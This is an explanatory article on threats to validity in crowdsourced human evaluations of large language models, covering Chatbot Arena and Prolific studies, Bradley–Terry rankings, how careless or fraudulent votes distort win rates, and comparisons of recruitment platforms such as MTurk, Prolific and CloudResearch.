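# Threats to validity in crowdsourced human evaluations of AI systems

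## What a crowdsourced human evaluation measures

In a crowdsourced human evaluation, researchers or companies ask many people online, usually for pay, to judge an AI system or to do the same tasks as the system. Most such studies now concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A computer can grade an LLM on questions with known answers, but much of what people want from a chatbot, such as clear explanations and sensible advice, has no answer key, so developers ask people to judge it. The method works only if the participants are who they say they are, read the material and answer for themselves. A threat to a study's validity is anything that keeps its numbers from supporting the conclusions people draw from them.

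### One study from start to finish

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe a representative study. They recruited 23,404 participants in the US and the UK to compare 28 LLMs, using their employer, Prolific, which supplies researchers with paid online participants. Each participant saw two chat windows labelled only "Model A" and "Model B", chose a topic and typed a message that went to both models. The two replies appeared side by side. After at least three rounds, the participant could cast five votes, each for A, B or a tie. Four votes were on particular qualities, such as reasoning or communication style, and one was on the overall winner. The median participant took about 15 minutes, so at the study's rate of £9 an hour, the pay for a completed task was roughly £2.25.

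Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the vote, and sending both models the same message keeps the two conversations comparable. A careful design also randomizes which model appears on the left, because some people favour one side of a screen. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomizing the order of outputs and hiding which system produced each one whenever people grade them.

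The best-known evaluation of this kind is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Its participants are volunteers who write their own prompts and get free use of the models in return. They have a fourth voting button for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is difficult to hold so many different people to one grading scale. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the participant cast it before the models' names appeared.

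### From votes to a ranking

Each choice of the better of two outputs is a preference judgment, and the share of the judgments between two models that favour one of them is that model's win rate. With two models the analysis could stop there. With 28 it can't, because a model that happens to meet weak opponents will pile up wins. Researchers therefore usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives every competitor a single strength score, *s*, and links the scores to the chance of winning:

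$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst can set one model's score to zero. A computer then finds the other scores that make the observed votes most probable.

Suppose raters compare models A and B 100 times and prefer A 60 times. They compare B and C 300 times and prefer B 225 times. They never compare A and C.

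| Model | Votes won | Share won | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 60% | 1.50 |
| B | 265 of 400 | 66% | 1.10 |
| C | 75 of 300 | 25% | 0 |

Counting wins ranks B first, even though B lost to A, because three quarters of B's comparisons were against the weakest model. The Bradley–Terry scores rank A first. They also predict the result of the comparison that never took place. A's score is 1.50 higher than C's, which gives A an 82% chance of beating C. The model needs an extra term to handle ties, and Petrova and her co-authors used a version that has one.

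That 82% depends on assumptions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three: strength is transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other, and the votes are an unbiased sample of how the models perform. The basic formula also has no term for the participant, so a vote from someone who read both answers carefully has the same weight as one from someone who clicked without looking.

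The gaps between models' ratings are often small. In a sample leaderboard published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, the first model is rated 1124 and the tenth 1061. On the customary scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, the first would beat the tenth only about 59% of the time.

### What people use the judgments for

Preference studies like the two above inform decisions about which models to buy and release, and they also shape the models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects preference judgments, trains a second model to predict them, and adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly, so the participants' habits influence the chatbot's answers. LMArena has told its users that their votes already affect how developers train models and which ones they release. When Singh and colleagues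 raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic test that closely tracks Arena's ranking, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

Arena's votes are also used to validate LLM judges, such as the one in Arena-Hard, which grade other models' answers in place of a person. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, observe that the developers of Arena-Hard and three other popular automatic tests all reported a high correlation with Arena's votes to show that their judges agree with people. An error in the votes then counts in favour of any judge that shares it.

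Other studies ask participants to rate behaviour, such as whether a reply is harmful or honest, or whether a message contains hate speech. Developers use these ratings to train filters and to decide whether a model behaves acceptably. But the ratings depend on each participant's own standard, which can change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. The share of "both are bad" verdicts rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, which suggests that comparisons between models remained stable even as absolute verdicts became harsher. A developer who looked only at the absolute verdicts would have concluded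 that an unchanged model was getting worse.

A human baseline is a different kind of measurement, in which participants do the task themselves and their score is compared with the AI system's. Every claim of "super-human" performance depends on one. Policymakers also read baselines, notably in tests of models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry or biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, requires developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 baselines using a checklist and judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably.

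### Four questions about validity

Methodologists commonly divide validity into four parts, following a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses this scheme for trials of how access to AI affects people, and it applies equally well to preference studies.

Construct validity is the extent to which a study measures what it is meant to measure. In the Prolific study, 65% of the votes on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" were ties, compared with 10% of the votes on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that the conversations may have given participants little basis for judging safety. The second explanation is easy to believe because participants mostly asked for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and a tie in a chat about recipes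 is weak evidence that two models are equally safe.

Internal validity is whether the comparison is fair. Anonymous labels and random placement are meant to protect it, but it can fail before anyone votes. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to one release.

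External validity is a difficulty for any claim about "human preference", because people differ and results from one group may not carry over to another. Among participants aged 18 to 34, one model from the French company Mistral ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those over 55, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. A study with mostly young participants would have produced a different leaderboard that was accurate for young people.

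Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the sample is large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. For example, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, and four other models scored between them.

### Noise and bias

The 17 points between those two copies are random noise, which favours neither copy in advance and shrinks as votes accumulate. Systematic bias favours one side consistently, and collecting more votes does not reduce it. A study's design can turn bias into noise. For example, a participant who always clicks on the left would always favour the model shown there, but placing the models at random spreads those clicks over both. Selective publication turns noise into bias. If a company tests twenty versions and publishes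 only the highest score, that score is biased upward.

Careless votes push the measured win rate towards 50%, even though a random vote favours neither model. If the better model wins 70% of the considered votes, adding random votes lowers its measured win rate, and collecting more votes from the same crowd does not correct the error. Models with similar true scores can then change places. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, making one vote in ten random shifted models by up to five ranks.

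Careless ratings tend to lean one way. SSRS, a US survey firm, reports that bad participants in online polls often produce an extreme "positivity bias" that inflates the estimates. If careless raters also favor "yes" on a question such as "does this reply contain anything harmful?", a rare fault will look common.

Participants can answer carelessly even when they are still reading. Survey methodologists use the word satisficing for doing just enough to finish, by settling on an acceptable answer without weighing all the options. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) applies the idea to people who label tweets as hate speech or offensive language, and cites evidence that some participants will even give false answers to shorten a survey. In a preference study, satisficers might skim both replies and choose the tidier one. Their votes would be consistent and might well agree with one another, but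 they would measure layout.

### Who takes part

How participants enter a study affects what it measures. In a random sample, the researcher selects people by chance from a list of the population, and their known chances of selection justify a margin of error. In an opt-in sample, such as those Arena and Prolific supply, people sign themselves up. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as saying that researchers should avoid calling opt-in samples representative and that a margin of sampling error for one is misleading.

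Petrova and colleagues balanced their sample across 22 demographic groups and weighted the results to census figures. This corrects for age, ethnicity and politics, but not for other differences between people who sign up for paid studies and people who don't. A leaderboard's confidence intervals don't account for those differences either, because they describe how much a score would vary with more votes from the same crowd.

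Opt-in recruitment also makes large-scale fraud possible. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, gives the hypothetical example of someone who runs five AI bot accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, and makes $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's own randomly recruited panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average, so they would gain little from fraud.

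Bad responses come from five sources:

- Inattentive participants answer without reading or thinking enough for the answer to reflect the question.
- Bogus respondents, as Pew Research Center (2026) describes them, make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to finish quickly and collect the reward, and some are impostors who lie about who they are to get into a study.
- Professional respondents take studies so often that experience, or dependence on the income, may shape their answers.
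- Participants who use an LLM let it produce part or all of an answer that should be their own.
- Autonomous survey agents are AI systems that complete a study with no human answering.

The categories overlap, and other writers define them differently. SSRS, for instance, uses "professional" for people who answer at random for money, although a participant can take studies for a living and read every word. Fraudulent responses can come from people as well as machines. According to a January 2026 industry presentation cited by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, most survey fraud still comes from click farms, where low-paid workers operate rows of devices by hand.

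## How much bad responses can change a result

Whatever the source of the bad responses, the damage they do to a win rate depends on how many there are and which way they lean. Let the contamination rate, *c*, be the share of responses that do not reflect the considered judgment of the intended participant. Let *p* be model A's win rate among the valid responses, and let *b* be the rate at which the contaminated responses pick A. The study then records a mixture of the two:

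$$\text{observed win rate} = (1-c)\,p + c\,b$$

Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the error, *c*(*b* − *p*). The error cannot be larger than *c*, and it is zero if the bad responses favour A as often as the good ones do.

### One result, three kinds of contamination

Suppose a study collects 1,000 votes on two models. Of these, 800 are valid, and 60% of the valid votes (480) favour A. The other 200 are bad, so *c* is 0.20.

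| What the 200 bad votes do | *b* | Votes for A | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0.5 | 480 + 100 | 58% |
| Lean towards B | 0.1 | 480 + 20 | 50% |
| Lean towards A | 0.9 | 480 + 180 | 66% |

Random answers multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of votes that are random. When one vote in five is random, the lead falls from 10 points to 8. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of votes, so establishing a lead 0.8 times as large takes 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many votes. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 194 votes if none are random and about 305 if one in five is. A researcher who could identify and discard every random vote would need to collect only about 243, because discarding them multiplies the required number by 1/(1 − *c*), while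 leaving them in multiplies it by 1/(1 − *c*)². If half the votes are random and are left in, the study has to be four times as large. The extra votes help to show that A is ahead, but they don't bring the estimate of A's share back up from 58% to 60%.

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues adopted a rule for Arena that counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Under this rule, clicking "tie" every time has the same effect on the win rate as clicking at random, and *b* is exactly 0.5.

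When the bad votes lean towards B, a larger sample makes the researcher more confident in a false result. Hurried participants can cause this lean without any ill will if B's answers look tidier. In the table, 90% of the bad votes would have to go to B to erase A's lead, which is unlikely to result from skimming. But a smaller lead is much easier to erase. If A's true win rate is 52% and a fifth of the votes are bad, A's lead disappears once 42% of the bad votes go to A instead of 50%.

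Bad votes that favor model A can raise its win rate from 60% to 66%. This error is probably the hardest to catch, because the better model still wins and nobody has a reason to recheck the result.

A researcher can't tell from the observed win rate which of these things has happened. A result of 58% could come from a clean study of a model that wins 58% of the time, from a true rate of 60% with a fifth of the votes random, or from a true rate of 70% with 30% of the votes leaning towards B at *b* = 0.3. A researcher who has an outside estimate of *c* still doesn't know *b*, but can find worst-case bounds on *p* by trying every possible *b*.

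### What shrinkage looks like in real votes

Chatbot Arena's early data contain a gap between crowd and expert judgments that resembles the random-answer case. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, acting as experts, rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. The table gives GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to the crowd, the experts, and GPT-4 acting as a judge.

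| Who judged | Against Llama-2-13b | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| First expert | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Second expert | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 78.8% | 79.4% |

The crowd's figures are closer to 50% than either expert's. If we use the experts' verdicts as *p* and assume the bad votes are random, the formula gives a contamination rate between 15% and 33%, depending on the expert and the opponent. I would not rely on that estimate.

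The calculation treats the whole gap as the result of random clicking, but Chiang and colleagues attributed most of it to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, which people can do even when they read with some care. GPT-4 preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b even less often than the crowd did, and haste can't explain its choices.

Votes that look random can also come from careful raters. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When careful people split evenly between two answers, *p* really is close to 0.5. The split is then a finding about the models, although the individual votes look the same as random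 clicking.

### Rare behaviours

The formula works for any yes-or-no question if *p* stands for the true rate of "yes". Suppose that a chatbot's advice harmed 1% of its users, and that 5% of the participants in a survey say yes to every question, a habit that pollsters find in opt-in samples. The measured rate of harm would be 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, which is six times the true rate. About 84% of the reports of harm would come from the participants who say yes to every question.

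The same 5% of participants who say yes to everything would have little effect on the measured rate of a common experience. If half the users had found the chatbot helpful, the survey would report 52.5%. The error *c*(*b* − *p*) is larger in percentage points when a true "yes" is rare, and far larger relative to the true rate. Participants who say no to everything do not cancel this error, because 5% of them would only lower a true rate of 1% to 0.95%.

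A false floor of this kind also makes real differences look smaller. If the developer halves the share of users harmed, from 1% to 0.5%, the reported figure falls only from 5.95% to 5.48%. If a rival chatbot harms 2% of its users, twice the original 1%, its reported figure is 6.9%, only about 16% higher than the original chatbot's.

### Human baselines

Guessing by participants can lower a human baseline enough to change how an AI system compares with people. Suppose a test has four options per question and people who try score 90%. If participants guess on 15% of the questions, the baseline is 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 25%, or about 80%. An AI system that scores 85% then appears to beat people, although it scores five points lower than people who try. Guessing on about 8% of the questions is enough to lower the baseline to the system's 85%.

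The effect also depends on the number of answer options. On a true-or-false test, where a guess is right half the time, the same 15% of guessing lowers the baseline to 84%. On questions that ask for a written answer, where a guess is almost never right, the baseline falls to between 76% and 77%. Guessing lowers a baseline as long as people who try do better than chance. Participants who get their answers from an LLM may raise it.

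### Random votes in a ranking of 64 models

Bad votes matter on a leaderboard if they change the models' order. Random votes narrow the gaps between scores. On Arena's scale, making a fifth of the votes random shrinks a 70-point lead to 56 points and a 382-point lead to 263. But if the share of random votes is the same for every pair of models, the better model in each pair still tends to win, so the order should mostly stay the same.

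Random votes may reverse the order of two models if their share differs between the models. Suppose A beats a common opponent in 62% of valid votes and B beats it in 60%. If 25% of A's votes are random but only 5% of B's are, the recorded win rates are 59.0% for A and 59.5% for B. This could happen if the researchers tested the two models in different months or with different crowds.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of random votes using a public Chatbot Arena dataset of about 55,000 votes on 64 models. They treated the ranking from those votes as the true one, replaced some of the votes with random labels and ranked the models again. They tracked three arbitrarily chosen models.

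| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% but rose five at 10%, whereas a steady effect of contamination would move it in one direction. Zhao and colleagues report one outcome for each setting, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals. The natural comparison is with how far these models would have moved by chance if Arena had collected a fresh set of equally good votes.

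The three models together appear in fewer than 10% of the votes, or roughly 1,900 votes each at most. For a model that wins about half its battles, 1,900 votes leave a sampling error of about ±2.2 percentage points in its win rate, or ±16 points on Arena's scale. LMArena's published intervals are similar. On one leaderboard, a model with 2,061 votes had an interval of ±13 points and one with 1,273 votes had ±17. Ten neighbouring models on that leaderboard were within 13 points of one another, so chance alone could have put them in a quite different order.

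Replacing 190 of a model's 1,900 votes with random ones to simulate contamination changes only about 95 of them, because the other half match the original votes by chance. For a mid-ranked model, these changes mostly cancel out. Ignoring ties, the net effect is usually within 19 wins either way, or about ±7 points on Arena's scale, which is less than half the existing sampling error.

So the five-place shifts probably do not exceed ordinary sampling error. They are better evidence that the middle of this ranking was already uncertain than that a model will move five places if 10% of voters are careless. To separate the two effects, someone would have to repeat the random replacement hundreds of times and compare the spread of ranks with the spread from resampling the original votes. The 10% is also an assumption. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to estimate how many of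 Arena's voters are apathetic.

Random votes can distort the result of a large study too. If they lower a result from 60% to 58%, the change is about the size of the sampling error with 1,900 votes. With 50,000 votes on the same pair, the sampling error shrinks to about ±0.4 points but the two-point bias remains, so the confidence interval is narrow and excludes the true 60%.

### When two votes decide first place

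*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes must be removed to change the top of a leaderboard. Its method estimates how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models' scores, deletes the votes that most support the current order, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the order changes. In the same Arena data, deleting two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the first and second models, both versions of GPT-4.

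In each of the two votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model. One participant had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which rated the answers in each pair as easy to tell apart and both times chose the one the participant had rejected. The participants may have been careless, or they may have had reasons of their own.

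Upsets affect a Bradley–Terry score more than expected results do. If the fitted scores give a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up. Random clicking makes upsets more common. In a matchup that the stronger model should win 90% of the time, making a fifth of the votes random raises the share of upsets from 10% to 18%.

However, careless votes occur more or less at random, so deleting two carefully chosen votes does not simulate their effect. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Similarly, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that reversing three well-chosen votes changed the top model, while 30 random changes barely affected the overall ranking. Even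 30 reversals chosen to disrupt the overall order as much as possible switched only about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of models. Deliberate manipulation is a separate danger because people trying to promote a model all vote in its favor, and a small share of such votes can change the top of a ranking.

The two-vote result mainly reflects how close the leading models were. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on 109,892 NBA games, whose results don't depend on careless participants, and changed the top team by deleting 17 games, or about 0.015%. In the Arena data, they had to delete 38 votes to change the top model after removing the second-placed model, and 63 after removing the second- to fifth-placed models. On MT-Bench, which has 80 demanding questions and mostly graduate students as judges, they had to delete 92 of the 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges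 and careful questions explain why it took more deletions. That may be right, but MT-Bench also ranks only six models, which leaves more room between them.

Leading models often have nearly equal scores. In a 2026 Arena list of the best text models at each price, Claude Fable 5 scored 1506 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1505. A one-point lead means winning 50.14% of the votes. A study would need about 950,000 direct comparisons between the two models, all valid, to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead.

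### Ranks that allow for uncertainty

Arena's ranking method takes some account of uncertainty in the scores. Chiang and colleagues describe a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. Under a rule of this kind, Huang and colleagues had to delete 29 votes to change which models ranked first in the Arena data. Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted a change only when the intervals of two neighbouring models separated in the opposite order, which took on average 13 times as many alterations as a simple swap.

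Under this rule, a model with few votes can rank above one with a higher rating, because its interval is wide and few models are clearly above it. On the LMArena leaderboard with the ten close neighbours, a model rated 1369 on 199 votes ranked 21st, while a model rated 1381 on 2,061 votes ranked 32nd. The rule also does not guard against bias. If a fifth of the votes lean towards one model, that model's interval will shift upwards.

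Small shifts in win rates are more likely to reorder a leaderboard with more models, because the gaps between models are smaller. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 10,461 comparisons among six models, with two crowdworkers and two screened experts judging each comparison. Switching from the experts' verdicts to the crowd's typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points. The order of the six models did not change, but Jha calculates that this was partly luck. Shifts of that size would displace at least one model 28% of the time on a six-model leaderboard, 86% of the time with ten models spread over the same range, and more than 99% of the time with twenty.

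The calculation assumes that each model's win rate shifts independently of the others. This assumption suits a change of crowd better than random clicking, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. Jha also looked at the 2,885 individual comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Most of these reversals cancel out in a win rate, but they all remain in the training data if a developer trains a model on the individual votes.

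## Choosing where to recruit participants

In Jha's data, switching from experts to crowdworkers typically changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points. Less reliable crowdworkers can distort results far more. On one popular platform in 2024, people who agreed that "I talk a lot" also tended to agree that "I rarely talk", even after the usual data cleaning.

### Who joins, and who checks them

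Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is an open marketplace that dates from 2005. Workers register themselves, browse a list of small tasks and earn a set amount for each, with a minimum of one cent. Whoever posted the task can refuse to pay for bad work. Prolific, a competitor, argues in its *Methodological justification pack* that MTurk verifies identity less rigorously and that very low pay attracts people who want to finish as many tasks as possible with minimal effort.

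Prolific and CloudResearch Connect maintain their own pools of participants, mainly for researchers. Minimum pay is $8.00 an hour on Prolific and $6.50 on Connect. Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers* describes more than 110 checks in addition to an outside identity-verification tool, which is meant to ensure that each participant is a unique, real person. Researchers normally see only an ID code, so they have to trust the platform about who each participant is. Identity verification also doesn't confirm a participant's occupation, such as whether someone who claims to be a nurse is a nurse.

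Survey exchanges such as Cint supply participants from many other companies' panels, and a sample can pass through several companies before it reaches the researcher. For a 2024 survey of 11,114 adults, Pew Research Center got its sample from CloudResearch, which had sourced it from Cint's Lucid Marketplace, as Mercer (2026) explains in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. Each panel recruits and rewards people in its own way, and the researcher has no control over this. CloudResearch, which sells safeguards against poor responses, estimates that 30–40% of responses from such sources are poor without safeguards.

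Annotation vendors hire people by the hour to label data for AI developers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes how Meta used a labelling platform to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Everyone received training, and auditors read the annotators' written explanations of their choices. Annotators working under these conditions are more attentive than people paid one cent per task, but the median annotator supplied 67 comparisons, so one unreliable annotator harms the data more than one unreliable survey participant does. A client who never meets the annotators also relies on the vendor to know who is doing the work.

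A site with unpaid visitors, such as Arena, gives nobody a financial reason to click through thousands of votes. But its operator can't choose who votes, and the people with the strongest reason to vote repeatedly are those who want a particular model to win. Open links are risky for surveys too. In May 2020, health researchers at Rutgers University advertised a survey of LGBTQ people on social media, hoping for 1,000 responses in three months. They got 1,251 in two days, according to Vice's *Academics Say Bots Keep Targeting Their Research on LGBTQ Health*. Many were duplicates or had been completed in about 30 seconds, although the survey had about 50 questions.

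Random-sample panels avoid this because nobody can volunteer for them. In a 2023 Pew comparison, 8% of opt-in participants answered "yes" to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. In the random-sample panels, only 1–2% did. However, Jost (2026) notes in *The Price of Convenience* that even a modest random sample often costs more than a research budget allows, and recommends looking first at existing surveys, some of which accept questions from outside researchers.

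Researchers can recruit experts through employers, professional networks or a filter on a general platform. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, used all three routes but added checks for the Prolific recruits, because the platform's job filters rely mostly on self-reports. The researchers compared each person's stated role, years of experience and use of AI, and excluded those who did not fit the target group.

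### The decline of Mechanical Turk

In the first half of 2015, more than 40% of the articles in two leading psychology journals included at least one MTurk study. In the summer of 2018, researchers noticed a surge of poor answers from a small set of locations. Turk Prime, which became CloudResearch, traced about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms, as the Association for Psychological Science reported in *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For*.

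Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2022), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, compared MTurk with Prolific, CloudResearch and two commercial panels on attention, comprehension and honesty, among other measures. Only Prolific did well on every measure without quality filters. CloudResearch also did well once filters were applied, but MTurk's data remained very poor. A participant's approval rating, the share of past work that clients had accepted, did not predict quality. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, also found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch passed more attention checks than those from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or a pool of undergraduates.

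The lowest estimate came from Webb and Tangney, who in 2022 judged fewer than 3% of their MTurk responses valid. That share is too low to use for estimating contamination because 373 of the 529 supposed participants had never completed the task, as Cuskley and Sulik (2024) point out in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*.

In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) paid participants on every platform the same $1.15 to respond to 27 pairs of contradictory statements about themselves. Careful participants who agree with one statement in a pair should mostly disagree with the other, so responses to the two should be negatively correlated.

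| Sample, 2024 | Participants | "I talk a lot" with "I rarely talk" | Pairs clearly negative | Pairs clearly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 100 | −0.56 | 21 of 27 | 0 |
| Prolific | 100 | −0.48 | 23 of 27 | 0 |
| MTurk, open to all | 400 | +0.46 | 0 | 26 |
| MTurk, over 500 tasks and 95% approval | 600 | +0.27 | 0 | 26 |

The correlations turned positive because careless participants often give the same or nearly the same answer to consecutive items. Someone who ticks "agree" for every item, for example, agrees with both statements in each pair of opposites. Random clicking would instead have pulled the correlations towards zero. If these workers rated a chatbot, their ratings of "helpful" and "unhelpful" might be positively correlated.

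Kay then removed everyone who answered too fast, repeated one answer for over half the survey or failed two of four attention checks. These criteria removed 47% of the open sample, and 18 of the 27 pairs were still positive. They removed 61% of the workers with high approval ratings, and seven pairs were still positive. Evidently, clients can rarely reject a person's work even when it isn't good, so a high rating doesn't establish quality.

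The gap between MTurk and Prolific was still there a year later. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms, accepting only US residents with approval ratings above 98%. They found signs of LLM use in the answers of over 80% of MTurk participants and under 10% of Prolific participants.

MTurk can still produce good ratings if researchers are willing to build a private pool of workers there. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) compared MTurk workers whom the researchers had already vetted over a longer study with Prolific participants who met strict approval criteria. It repeated the test five times on each platform with new groups. The average scores for individual clips correlated at 0.94 between platforms, although Prolific participants marked frozen frames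 down more heavily. The vetting distinguishes this result from Kay's, but it probably isn't worthwhile for a researcher who needs only one batch of votes.

### The largest comparison and its sponsor

The broadest recent comparison of recruitment platforms is Gordon and colleagues' *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint. The researchers recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms and scored them on seven measures of behaviour. Platforms with their own panels did best on nearly every measure, exchanges did worst, and hybrids fell in between. These differences were several times larger than any effect of AI agents, which the researchers detected almost only on MTurk.

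*The AI agent debate in online research*, by Prolific's chief executive (Bradley, 2026), converts these results into prices. It reports that a participant who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on a platform with its own panel and $74.43 on an exchange. The method is sound, since the price of a usable response is the price per response divided by the share that are usable. But the ratio between the two prices depends on the threshold, and a strict one favors the platform with better participants. The gap was much smaller in the 2023 comparison by Douglas and colleagues, where a good participant cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on MTurk at equal base pay.

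Retraction Watch reports in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that Prolific funded the 2026 study and employs two of its authors, including the lead author. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that outsiders can't test the company's tool for detecting agents. His objection casts more doubt on the study's counts of agents than on its ranking of platforms, which is based on how people answered.

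Platform settings can matter as much as the choice of measures. When Peer and colleagues first circulated their comparison of platforms, CloudResearch complained that they had switched off its quality tools before collecting the data. The published paper includes a second study with the filters on, in which CloudResearch did well. Prolific's help pages list the paper among those that "independently compared" the platforms, although four members of the team were affiliated with Prolific.

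Kay's antonym study, which Kay's college paid for, also favours vetted platforms over MTurk. Celebi, Exley and colleagues' *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used people in a laboratory as a benchmark and found high quality on some platforms but not others. The advantage of vetted platforms over MTurk is therefore well supported. There isn't good evidence for ranking Prolific against Connect, because their results in Kay's study were close and most of the people who have ranked them work for one or the other.

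Studies need to allow for some bad data even when they recruit from a good source. Justin Sulik, Cuskley's co-author, expects 5–10% of responses to be junk, depending on the platform.

### People who are not who they say they are

Many of the suspected "bots" that alarmed researchers after 2018 turned out to be people. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues spent five years tracing them and reported the results in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss et al., 2026). They surveyed MTurk workers with a history of good or bad data and showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. Among the workers with bad records, 96% used the Indian word, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant.

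These workers' other answers looked human too. They said "yes" more often than "no", which helps a person qualify for studies, and they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. Litman's team then held video interviews with people whose surveys looked automated. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that the team also found online groups trading tips on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs.

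Litman's company sells protection against such people, but that financial interest doesn't explain away the eggplant results or the interviews. A larger limitation is that the studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before AI agents could complete a survey convincingly. They also examined accounts with bad records, so they can't be used to estimate the share of impostors on a platform today.

A purchased account keeps its previous owner's approval rating and stated country, so filtering on either will not exclude the buyer. An identity check at sign-up would not catch a later sale either, unless the platform repeated it. Researchers can run their own checks. Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub*, a public dashboard, tracks whether an internet address is outside the target country, whether five or more responses share the same coordinates, and whether two responses come from the same device.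 Device checks are the most robust of these for finding duplicates, because they still work after someone changes their internet address or resets their browser.

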